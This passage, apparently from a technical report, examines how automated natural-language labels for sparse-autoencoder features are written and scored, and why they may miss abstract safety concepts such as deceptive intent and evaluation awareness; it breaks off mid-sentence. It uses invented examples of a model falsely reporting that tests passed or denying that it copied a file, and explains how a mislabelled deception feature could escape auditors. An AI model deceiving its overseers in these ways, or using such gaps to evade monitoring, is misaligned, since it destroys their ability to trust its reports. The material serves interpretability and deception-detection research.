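# Token-pattern explanations of language model features and their limits for abstract safety concepts

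## Features, token patterns and safety concepts

A token-pattern explanation is a short description, in ordinary language, of the text that one component of a language model responds to. Researchers collect passages on which the component takes a high value (its activating text) and ask a second language model, the explainer, what the passages have in common. Researchers now usually name the components they extract from a model this way, because current methods produce far too many for people to read through. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies neural networks by examining their internal computations as well as their answers.

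Python code suits the method well. To use someone else's code, a programmer writes a line containing the word "import". Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of model components, labels one component "import statements in Python code", and that component is active on about one token in 9,000. Anyone can check such a label by predicting where the component will be active in new code and comparing the prediction with where it is active.

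A component that tracks intent to deceive could be active on replies that share no words. For example, one model might tell a user that a program passed its tests when it failed them, and another might answer "no" when asked whether it copied a file that it did copy. "No" is also the honest answer from a model that didn't copy the file. An explainer that searches for a common phrase may find nothing, or may pick out something that happened to accompany deception in the passages it received. The same problem arises for a component that tracks awareness of being tested.

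### Tokens, activations and neurons

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

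An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the modules have added so far. The activation at the word "no" can therefore hold a good deal of information about the conversation before it, so it makes sense to look there for something as abstract as intent.

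A neuron is a single unit of the network, one number in such a vector. Many neurons respond to more than one concept, and researchers call these polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition is the leading explanation for why this happens. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) uses the term for a network that represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature gets its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own mixture of neurons. The directions overlap a little, which does little harm as long as few of the features occur at once. In the paper's simplest example, a small network has two dimensions in which to store five features. It stores only the two most important features if they are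 all common, but can store more, with some interference, if they are rare.

Neurons can mix concepts even without superposition, as Bricken and colleagues show with an example. A network has one on-off neuron, and its text contains four equally common patterns, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network can predict the token after A with certainty but must split its probability evenly among three tokens in the other cases, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training minimises loss, so it favours the neuron that fires on both patterns, even though that neuron is harder to interpret.

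### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers therefore look for directions instead of neurons. A feature is a direction or unit in activation space that they treat as standing for one concept. The glossary of *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) reserves "feature" for a true but unknown property of the data and calls the unit that a method finds a "latent", since the two may not match. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature both predict the concept and causally affect it. Most papers use the term more loosely, for any unit a method finds, whatever it turns out to track.

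The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes a value for each feature $i$ from the activation $x$:

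$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is a learned direction, $b_i$ a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features, each along its own output direction $d_i$, with a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise

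$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, with $\lambda$ setting its strength. Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the network from avoiding the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate.

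To undo superposition, the dictionary needs more features than the activation has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. This sparsity makes the problem solvable, because there are far fewer ways to write a vector as a sum of a handful of directions than as a sum of many overlapping ones.

The loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features and has no term for meaning. The features come out numbered, not named, so someone has to work out afterwards what each one tracks. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples of how different the answers can be. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" tracks mathematics, while one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" tracks spelling mistakes.

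*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) defines a single-token feature as one whose activity comes overwhelmingly from one vocabulary item and its variants. One of the paper's measures, lexical purity, is the share of a feature's 20 strongest activating tokens that are the same word. Such a feature has a very clear token signature, which in this report means any word, phrase or short local pattern that reliably goes with a concept. Import statements also have a token signature, but it is much less clear whether deceptive intent does.

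*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a feature's encoder half as reading from the residual stream and its decoder half as writing into it. Features that respond to similar text can have different effects on the output. The import feature from Neuronpedia raises the score of "import" as the next token, while another Neuronpedia feature, labelled "the Python keyword 'import'", lowers it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) points out that such labels are based entirely on activating text, so they don't by themselves show how a feature affects the model's behaviour.

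### Probes and steering

To build a probe, a researcher first picks a concept, then gathers examples with and without it, records the model's activations on them, and trains a simple classifier, usually a linear one, to separate the two groups. A linear probe computes a score $w \cdot x + c$, so it too amounts to a direction. Researchers often report a probe's performance as an AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, so it does not determine how many false alarms a probe will raise at a given threshold, and for rare behaviour that number can decide whether the probe is useful. Barez and colleagues add that a plain probe shows which information a researcher can decode from the activations, and that showing the model uses this information requires an intervention.

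Steering is such an intervention. The researcher adds a direction $v$ to the activations, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha v$, and observes how the behaviour changes as $\alpha$ grows or turns negative. With an SAE, researchers usually steer by clamping, which means fixing one feature at a chosen value, often a multiple of its highest value in ordinary text, and letting the decoder pass the altered activation to the rest of the model. Ronge and colleagues describe a demonstration by Templeton's team in which clamping a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum changed the model's advice from walking to the grocery store to walking across the bridge. Steering can show that a direction affects the output, but it doesn't show whether the direction has the same effect at the strengths at which it normally occurs.

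### What a "deception" label can mean

Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A one-word label doesn't distinguish them, and for safety it helps to separate four meanings.

A feature labelled with a safety concept may respond only to a particular word. One feature on Neuronpedia has two rival labels, "references to lies and deception" and "instances of the word 'lie' and its variations in different contexts". The next tokens it promotes most strongly include "utenant", the rest of "lieutenant", ranked between "lies" and "lie". This favours the narrower label. Neuronpedia also lists a feature labelled "references to deception, manipulation, and falsehoods" in layer 0 of Google's Gemma 2 model. This is the first layer, where the network has done little of the processing needed to infer motives.

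A feature label that mentions deception may describe a topic. A truthful newspaper report on a fraud, for example, is about deception throughout. A feature labelled "phrases related to deception and dishonesty" on Neuronpedia promotes "investigators", "regulators", "shareholders" and "Congress", which are words likely to follow a verb such as "misled". Several explainer models may produce similar labels without specifying whose deception they concern. For one feature of the chat version of Gemma 2, Neuronpedia lists labels from three explainer models, and all three are paraphrases of "dishonesty". The site drew the passages for that feature from the Pile, a large collection of existing documents. Those documents contain lies told by people and fictional characters, but no output from the model under study.

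The term "deception" may describe an act, a misleading statement by the model itself. Even then, *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why it can be unclear whether a false statement is deceptive. A model can say something false by mistake. It can contradict what it represents as true because a user asked it to play a spy, in which case it may not be fooling anyone. Or it can respond by trained reflex, for example if developers have fine-tuned it to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.

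Finally, the label may describe deceptive intent, which means making a statement in order to cause a belief that the model represents as false. This meaning matters most for a model that might mislead its developers during a safety test. Smith and colleagues illustrate it with a dog that whines at the door and then goes out to play. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it changes its approach once the owner becomes sceptical, we have more reason to think it is acting on what the owner believes. Evidence for intent comes from comparing behaviour across situations, but a single passage of activating text contains only one situation.

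The same distinctions apply to situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances it is running in. A feature might respond to the word "AI" or "test", or to stories about self-aware machines. Templeton and colleagues found a feature roughly of the latter kind among those active when a user asks the model about itself, and they warned that this does not show the model to be self-aware. A model might write "this looks like a test", perhaps only because similar sentences were common in its training data. Or it might detect that it is being tested and act differently for that reason, without saying so. Evaluation awareness is the part of situational awareness that concerns whether the model is being tested. Barez and colleagues list it among the reasons why good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

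### Representation, features and explanations

Disputes about "deception features" often mix up three questions: whether the model represents deception, whether a single feature represents it, and whether an explanation method can show that it does.

Under the two-part test that Ronge and colleagues adopt, a model represents a concept if some part of the model is active when the concept is present and changing that part changes the role the concept plays in the output. A model can behave in ways that people describe with a concept without passing this test. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, moves in which one piece steps aside to unmask an attack by another. An opponent can learn to expect these attacks, yet the program may contain nothing that represents them, because its search produces each move separately. Deception in a language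 model could in principle also be a pattern that observers recognise but that has no common cause inside the model.

A model can also represent a concept without having a dedicated feature for it. The concept may be spread over many directions or several layers, or lie along a curved surface that no single direction follows. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues point out that this does not show that the direction is the only or complete representation of refusal. A probe can also detect deception well without the model having a dedicated deception feature, since the probe can combine weak traces from hundreds of features.

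A feature may also represent the concept even when its explanation misses it. The explainer bases its label on what a limited set of passages share, so if the most visible common element is a topic or a turn of phrase, that is likely to become the label. A poor label is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, just as a label reading "deceptive intent" is weak evidence that the model has it.

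Auditors, who examine models for hidden goals or dangerous traits, depend on labels to choose which features to look at. Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features and say researchers usually inspect only about a hundred by hand. Google's PAIR research group offers a map of 16,384 Gemma features that users search by label. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by writing prompts about a concept and seeing which features became active, but they also used automatic labels, which they compared to variable names in a program, to take in the results at a glance. Scores for how well a label predicts a feature's activity help to weed out bad labels. But an auditor who searches for "deception" may find the feature for the word "lie" near the top of the list, while a feature that did track the model's intent would not appear if it were labelled "formal business correspondence".

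## How explanations are written from activating text, and how well they score

Language models began labelling the parts of other language models on a large scale in 2023. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 write short explanations for the neurons of GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then tested each explanation by using it to predict where the neuron would be active. When OpenAI announced the work, it gave deception as an example of something that might be hard to detect from a model's outputs alone.

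Researchers have since moved on to SAE features, but the steps are much the same. An explainer describes a feature's activating text, then a scorer, also a language model, uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other passages. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe each step in detail in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, and other researchers often use their software, Delphi.

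### Collecting, sampling and marking passages

Paulo and colleagues ran Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 on 10 million tokens of general text, cut into 256-token windows, and recorded where each SAE feature was active. The choice of text and window length affects which features anyone can label. In one SAE with 131,000 features, about 15% were never active on this text. That share fell to 5% with 1,024-token windows, the length used to train the SAE, and to 1% with 256-token windows of text closer to the SAE's training data.

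For each feature, the researchers then chose 40 passages of 32 tokens, or about 25 words each. The passages on which a feature is most strongly active tend to look most alike, and a label based only on them can be too narrow. For example, one feature's strongest passages were about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect, and the explainer described them that way. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths also contained "buff" and "Buffy". A label that also covered these words let a scorer classify other passages with 93% accuracy, compared with 74% for the narrow label.

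A common way to draw a wide sample of activating passages is to sort them by activation strength, divide them into ten equal groups and take a few from each. On average, labels written from a wide sample scored slightly better than labels written from the strongest passages, but a wide sample can hide what a feature responds to. For a feature active on descriptions of food, often leftovers, the wide sample led to a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, with 54% accuracy, while the strongest passages led to a label about food, with 89%.

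The prompt puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their activation strengths after each passage. It also contains worked examples. In one, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", and the sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to be concise, ignore uninformative passages and not list alternative interpretations.

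These instructions produce readable labels, but they also favour explanations based on a single pattern in or near the marked words. That suits an import feature better than a feature that depends on how two distant statements relate. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do badly on features that depend on longer contexts, and left those features for future work. Longer passages would have required either fewer examples or a more powerful and expensive explainer. With 32-token passages, labelling a million features cost about $200.

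### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Bills and colleagues scored explanations by simulation. The scorer receives an explanation and a passage, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$ and the true activations $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

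Here $\bar s$ and $\bar a$ are averages over the tokens. Perfect predictions score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Scores rose when GPT-4 revised its explanations after generating counterexamples and checking them, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter test, under which a neuron should be active on all text that refers to the concept and on no other text. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations had high error rates on this test.

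Simulation takes a lot of compute, because the scorer has to make a prediction for every token. It also tends to score broad labels too highly, as EleutherAI, the research group that developed Delphi, explained in a July 2024 blog post. For example, a feature might be active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" would have high recall, meaning that it covers most of the activating text, but low precision, because it also covers a lot of other text. A scorer that predicts activity on every "stop" can still achieve a high correlation, especially if most of the test passages are activating ones.

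Paulo and colleagues therefore treat an explanation as a classifier. The detection score is how well a scorer, given the explanation, separates passages that activate the feature from passages that do not. Suppose that there are equal numbers of both, and that the scorer accepts a share $h$ of the activating passages and a share $f$ of the non-activating ones. Its accuracy is then

$$D = \frac{h + (1-f)}{2}$$

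and guessing gives 0.5. Some researchers report an AUROC instead.

The fuzzing score measures how well a scorer can use the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones where the feature is active. In EleutherAI's version, the scorer receives 70 passages that activate the feature. The marks are correct in 50 of them, and in the other 20 they are on randomly chosen tokens where the feature is inactive.

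A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could recognise a marked "is" as the right sort of word, but such verbs are so common that the label was little help in picking out the passages where the feature was active. EleutherAI researchers who inspected fuzzing results by hand also found that the scorer failed badly on wrongly marked passages, even though the marks were on random words.

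### A wrong label with a good score

Two invented features show how much a detection score depends on the choice of non-activating passages. The first, an import feature, is correctly labeled "import statements in Python code". The scorer accepts 48 of 50 activating passages and 2 of 50 passages drawn at random from text where the feature is inactive. It therefore classifies 96 of the 100 passages correctly, for a detection score of 0.96.

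The other feature is active when a model's statement contradicts a fact from earlier in the conversation. In the activating text, an assistant copies a file or fails a test, then denies it several hundred tokens later. The researcher gives the explainer only the 32 tokens around each denial, so its input contains dozens of variations on "No, I did not copy that file" but none of the earlier facts they contradict. The explainer therefore describes the feature as "confident first-person denials".

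The scorer accepts 45 of 50 activating passages under this label, and 5 of 50 random passages. The label's score is therefore (45 + 45)/100, or 0.90, which most researchers would consider very good. If the random passages are replaced with 50 honest denials, on which the feature is inactive, the scorer accepts 45 of those as well. The score drops to (45 + 5)/100, or 0.50, so the label does no better than chance at separating the activating passages from honest denials, which is the distinction that matters for safety.

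Random passages would rarely reveal this. If a share $q$ of the non-activating passages are honest denials, the scorer accepts a share $f = 0.9q + 0.1(1-q)$ of them all, and the detection score is

$$D = 0.90 - 0.40\,q$$

If one passage in a thousand is an honest denial, a random sample of 50 passages has about a 5% chance of containing at least one.

The correct label might score worse than the wrong one. Suppose the scorer receives the label "denials that contradict an earlier fact" with the same short passages. It finds no earlier fact in them, so it might accept only 10 of the 50 activating passages and none of the random ones, for a score of 0.60. A researcher who keeps the label with the highest score would discard the correct one.

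Fixing this takes both longer passages and closer negatives. With longer passages alone, the explainer could find the contradiction, but the wrong label would still score 0.90 against random text. With honest denials as negatives but short passages, the test would expose the wrong label, but the scorer could not confirm the right one, because an honest denial and a false one can be word for word the same. Fuzzing would not help, because the feature is active on every passage in a fuzzing test, whether the marks are right or wrong, so the test would never include an honest denial.

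Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem with random negatives. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text, so a random sample is unlikely to contain the same token in a different context. The test then can't show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts. EleutherAI tried taking negatives from text that activates features with similar directions. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for negatives that resemble the activating passages, to catch labels that are too broad. Other researchers insert a feature's typical words into unrelated text and check whether the feature becomes active. A search for similar wording could well find honest denials, if the text contained any.

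Evidence on passage length is less clear. Paulo and colleagues found that it made little difference to scores, as expected if most features depend on nearby words. A minority of features could still depend on more distant text without much effect on a typical score.

### Scores on real features

In their main tests on Gemma 2, Paulo and colleagues found a median detection score of 0.74 and a median fuzzing score of 0.76. Labels taken at random from other features scored 0.51 on both, so the typical label is informative. But at a detection score of 0.74, the scorer still misclassifies about one passage in four, and a quarter of the features had detection scores below 0.63. Single neurons did worse than SAE features, with medians between 0.53 and 0.62 even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons at each token.

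Better explainers seem unlikely to raise these scores much. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and a human all had median detection scores of 0.74 or 0.75. Step-by-step reasoning made little difference, and neither did showing the explainer more than 40 passages. The scores partly match human judgement. When people rated how well 81 explanations fitted the text, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

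In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne judged whether Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of an SAE for a small Gemma 2 model were accurate, complete and readable. Nineteen labels (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was mainly about what the model would output next, a problem that output-based descriptions address. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or far too long. One of these three used 89 words for a pattern that the researchers described in 14.

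They then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses by writing new text to see whether the feature became active, making up cases meant to disprove its current explanation, and steering the model. On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across three tests, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts with similar tools scored 67.6%.

The experts' low score reflects the test more than the quality of their labels. For one feature, Delphi's label was "The phrase 'so far'", with a detection score of 97.5%. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activated the feature. It scored 59%. For another feature, the human label described predicting a next word related to applications and scored 55%, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that careful, qualified labels are harder for a scorer to apply.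 They also found that their agent's labels became more like Delphi's as they adjusted its instructions to improve its scores. In one run, the agent rephrased a label 45 times to gain 2%, without investigating the feature any further.

The study is small, and the researchers themselves decided what counted as a good label. They take the human experts' low scores as weak evidence that label scores have a ceiling, possibly because many features have no clean one-sentence description. But the tests may favour short labels that name visible words, which would explain the human results at least as well. Both explanations could be true. The second is more worrying for deceptive intent, because any accurate label would have to mention what the model represents as true and what it is trying to make someone believe.

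### Features with good labels that miss cases

A description can be accurate for all of a feature's activating text even if the feature is inactive on other text of the same kind. For example, a feature whose activating passages are all harmful requests may be inactive on many other harmful requests. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure how often this happens. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short activating passages and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it is active. They leave the feature's label out of the prompt because in early tests labels made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently by being too general.

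In an SAE with about a million features, 2,061 were tested, and most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 with label scores of at least 0.9, only 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne nevertheless cite this work as finding poor sensitivity in the majority of interpretable features. The failures that did occur seem to be real. Annotators who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its activating passages, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages.

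One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant text because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a mathematics feature may be inactive on algebra because there is a separate algebra feature. If the same thing happened to a deception feature, an auditor who monitored it could miss a whole type of deception, even if every passage that activated the feature looked like deception.

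Tian and colleagues excluded features that were rarely active and those that often became inactive when the researchers shortened the passages. At the largest SAE size, the two filters together removed 79% of features. They would probably have removed the invented denial feature too, since it would become inactive once the earlier fact was cut. The results therefore apply mostly to common features that depend on nearby text.

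Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. *FADE* (2025), which evaluates descriptions on four measures, similarly found that the narrower features of larger SAEs were harder to describe well. A slightly wrong description may still activate a broad feature but miss a narrow one.

Paulo and colleagues found higher detection and fuzzing scores for an SAE with 131,000 features than for one with 16,000. This may be partly because the negative examples are random passages, which resemble a feature's activating text less when the feature is narrower. A larger SAE could then score better even if its labels were no more precise.

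### Good scores without a trained model

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score shows that an SAE has found something the model learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models, which are openly available language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on versions of the same models with random numbers in place of the learned parameters, which left the models unable to write a sentence or deceive anyone.

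For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap between the versions was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer model. As a control, the researchers also gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared, so that nothing consistent marked it as the same word, and the scores fell to near chance.

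The likely reason is that even a random network preserves information about which token it received. If "return" always enters as the same vector, an SAE can find a feature for "return", and an explainer can describe it easily. Heap and colleagues tested how closely features followed single tokens by measuring the entropy of their activity:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on vocabulary item $v$, within the passages used to write its explanation. Entropy is zero for a feature that is active on only one token, and it grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way.

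Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average score can come from features with obvious token signatures. A high average is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found a feature as abstract as intent, or that an explainer could describe such a feature if the SAE had found one. Their experiments cover only one family of models, and they don't conclude that SAEs fail to find learned features.

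Paulo and colleagues made a different comparison. They kept the trained language model but replaced the SAE with a random one, and the scores fell to about 0.55. An SAE therefore has to be trained to score well, even though the language model may not have to be.

### Several descriptions for one feature

Some features may score badly because no single description fits them. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) write five descriptions for each neuron or SAE feature. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of its activations and use a sentence-embedding model to group them by meaning into five clusters. An explainer then describes each cluster from its 20 most strongly activating passages. For one GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning, the method produced separate descriptions for quantities, articles such as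 "a", and opinions.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues have a language model write ten texts that fit it, then measure how well the neuron's activity separates these from 1,000 random texts. On GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the single descriptions by Bills and colleagues. Some of this gain comes from having five attempts, and the average over all five was only 0.65. On SAE features, the best of five only matched an existing output-based method on GPT-2 Small, at 0.57, and scored slightly lower on Gemma 2, at 0.54 against 0.58.

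Ma and colleagues also write structured explanations for features with more than one meaning. Such methods help when a feature responds to several things that are each easy to describe, but the denial feature has a different problem. Clustering would probably sort its passages by topic and give labels such as "denials about files" and "denials about test results", which would each be wrong for the same reason as the single label. PRISM does use passages of up to 512 tokens, so the explainer's input might at least include the earlier fact.

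### Human diagnosis of 16,384 features

A low score can mean that the label is bad or that the feature has no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* criticises the usual tests for not distinguishing these causes, and proposes ways to evaluate features without labels. Kim and colleagues instead asked people to work out why a score was low. In November 2026 they reported results from DECODE, their visual tool for checking automatic labels, on all 16,384 features of an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B.

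For each feature, DECODE shows activating passages from four levels of activation strength, with labels from three explainers (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each label has a detection score, a fuzzing score and an embedding score. The embedding score measures how much more similar the label is to activating passages than to other text. Three people with interpretability research experience each spent about two hours sorting features into five categories.

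The experts started with pairs of similar features, looking for incoherent splitting, where two features divide one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked fine until the expert compared the two. Next, the experts judged whether the labels explained the remaining features well. If not, they looked for the cause. "Missed syntax" means the explainers overlooked a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word. "Missed context" means they overlooked a shared topic, domain or tone. "Noisy activation" means the passages had no coherent pattern.

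| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

By these counts, about half the features had good labels and most of the rest were noisy. Kim and colleagues conclude that the SAE is the main problem, and that better explainer prompts would therefore fix few of the failures.

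The totals are less reliable than they appear because the experts gave a final category by hand to only 88, 85 and 106 features, and a simple classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors later relabelled 233 of the hand-sorted features, with more time for each. The comparison used macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms in each category and averages over the categories, with 1 as a perfect score. Against these new labels, the experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's scored between 0.23 and 0.29. The finding that noise was the most common failure is more reliable than any single feature's category, because all three experts reached it independently.

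Kim and colleagues also tried sorting the features by their scores alone. On the 233 rechecked features, this method labelled 58% of the noisy ones as well explained and correctly identified only 10%, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. However, the experts were stricter in general and recognised only 55% to 75% of the well-explained features, compared with 84% for the scores. The 58% also depends on the sample, which included many ambiguous features because the tool was designed to select them for the experts to label. It depends on the pass mark too, which was an average score of 0.35. This is low for tests on which guessing scores 0.5, and a higher pass mark might label fewer noisy features as well explained.

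A feature is called "noisy" when a person can find no common pattern in the passages provided, but it may still have a meaning, because a feature that depended on something outside those passages would look the same. The invented denial feature avoided this label only because denials happen to share similar wording. If the false statements had been more varied, an expert might well have called it noisy. Kim and colleagues suggest that features with several meanings, and those that mainly affect the output, may need their own category. Nobody has shown that the noisy half of this SAE contains abstract safety concepts, but these results don't rule it out.

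The experts disagreed most about what the explainers had missed. The first found ten times as many cases of missed context as of missed syntax, while the second found about five times as many cases of missed syntax as of missed context. These totals came from very few hand-labelled examples, since no expert had labelled more than six features as missed syntax or more than three as missed context. All three said this was the hardest stage.

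Syntactic features can be hard to label automatically. Among the 233 rechecked features, the labels missed syntax in 16 cases and context in 11, so surface patterns caused at least as many failures as topic and tone. One expert remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. Parkhamchuk and Payne found a similar failure when Delphi labelled a feature "short substrings" although it was active on tokens ending in "u". They note that current models have trouble spotting patterns in individual letters from a few examples. Unlike many other syntactic patterns, import statements repeat a whole word, which makes them easy to label.

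## Theoretical arguments about what token patterns can identify

The failures described so far could come from poor methods or from a limit that no text-based method could overcome. Any argument for such a limit must account for the fact that every feature has an exact description in terms of tokens.

### Why a description always exists

In the usual kind of language model, as Levinstein and Herrmann explain in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), each activation depends only on the current token and the ones before it. Once training has fixed the parameters, the value of feature $i$ at position $t$ is therefore a function of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_t$:

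$$f_i(x_t) = F_i(w_1, \dots, w_t)$$

A list of all the sequences for which $F_i$ is positive describes exactly when the feature is active. If the feature tracks deceptive intent, the list is a token pattern for deceptive intent in that model. Random sampling doesn't change this, because each sampled token joins the sequence before the model computes the next activation.

A feature for intent would therefore have some token pattern. But an explainer can use that pattern only if it has a short description, fits in the passages the explainer receives, and can be found from a few dozen examples.

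The full list is too long to be a useful description. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{150}$ possible passages of 32 tokens. The model's parameters are enough to compute $F_i$ and are far shorter than the list, but a reader would learn nothing from billions of numbers.

A model's deceptive behavior might have no description much shorter than the model itself. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is a huge table of stored responses, some of which an observer would call deceptive. Nothing inside the table would help anyone predict which other responses were deceptive. They point out that such a table is physically impossible, because storing every output of GPT-3 would take far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe. *A problem to solve before building a deception detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) gives more realistic examples of systems that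 may have no description much shorter than themselves, such as turbulent fluids and the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. However, the Game of Life also contains "gliders", stable shapes that travel across the grid and can easily be described without tracking every cell.

The limit on local descriptions can be stated exactly. Suppose a scorer receives only a window of text $w$, and the feature is active in a share $p_w$ of the cases in which that window occurs. The scorer can do no better than choose the more common answer for each window, so its accuracy is at most

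$$D_{\max} = \sum_w P(w)\,\max(p_w,\, 1-p_w)$$

For the invented denial feature, the highest score any label can reach is 0.50 if each exact wording of a denial is equally common in honest and false replies. Longer windows can raise this limit, which reaches 1 when the window includes everything the model has read.

### Rules that fit the same sample

A finite sample always fits more than one rule. Levinstein and Herrmann show that this is a serious problem even for truth, which is a simpler concept than intent. To train a probe for truth, researchers need sentences that they can label with confidence, which excludes disputed or ambiguous claims. Among the remaining sentences, truth nearly coincides with many other properties. A probe could score well by tracking whether a sentence is "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" or "true or asserted in textbooks". Researchers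 can remove some of these alternatives with better data, but removing all of them would require sentences whose labels they can't trust.

Levinstein and Herrmann then tested such probes on LLaMA 30B, an openly available model from Meta. Probes trained on statements about other topics correctly classified 81–83% of scientific facts and falsehoods. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–60%.

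Another approach does without labels and looks for a direction that behaves consistently, so that a sentence and its negation get probabilities that add up to 1. Consistency doesn't single out truth either. For any property $P$ of a sentence $x$,

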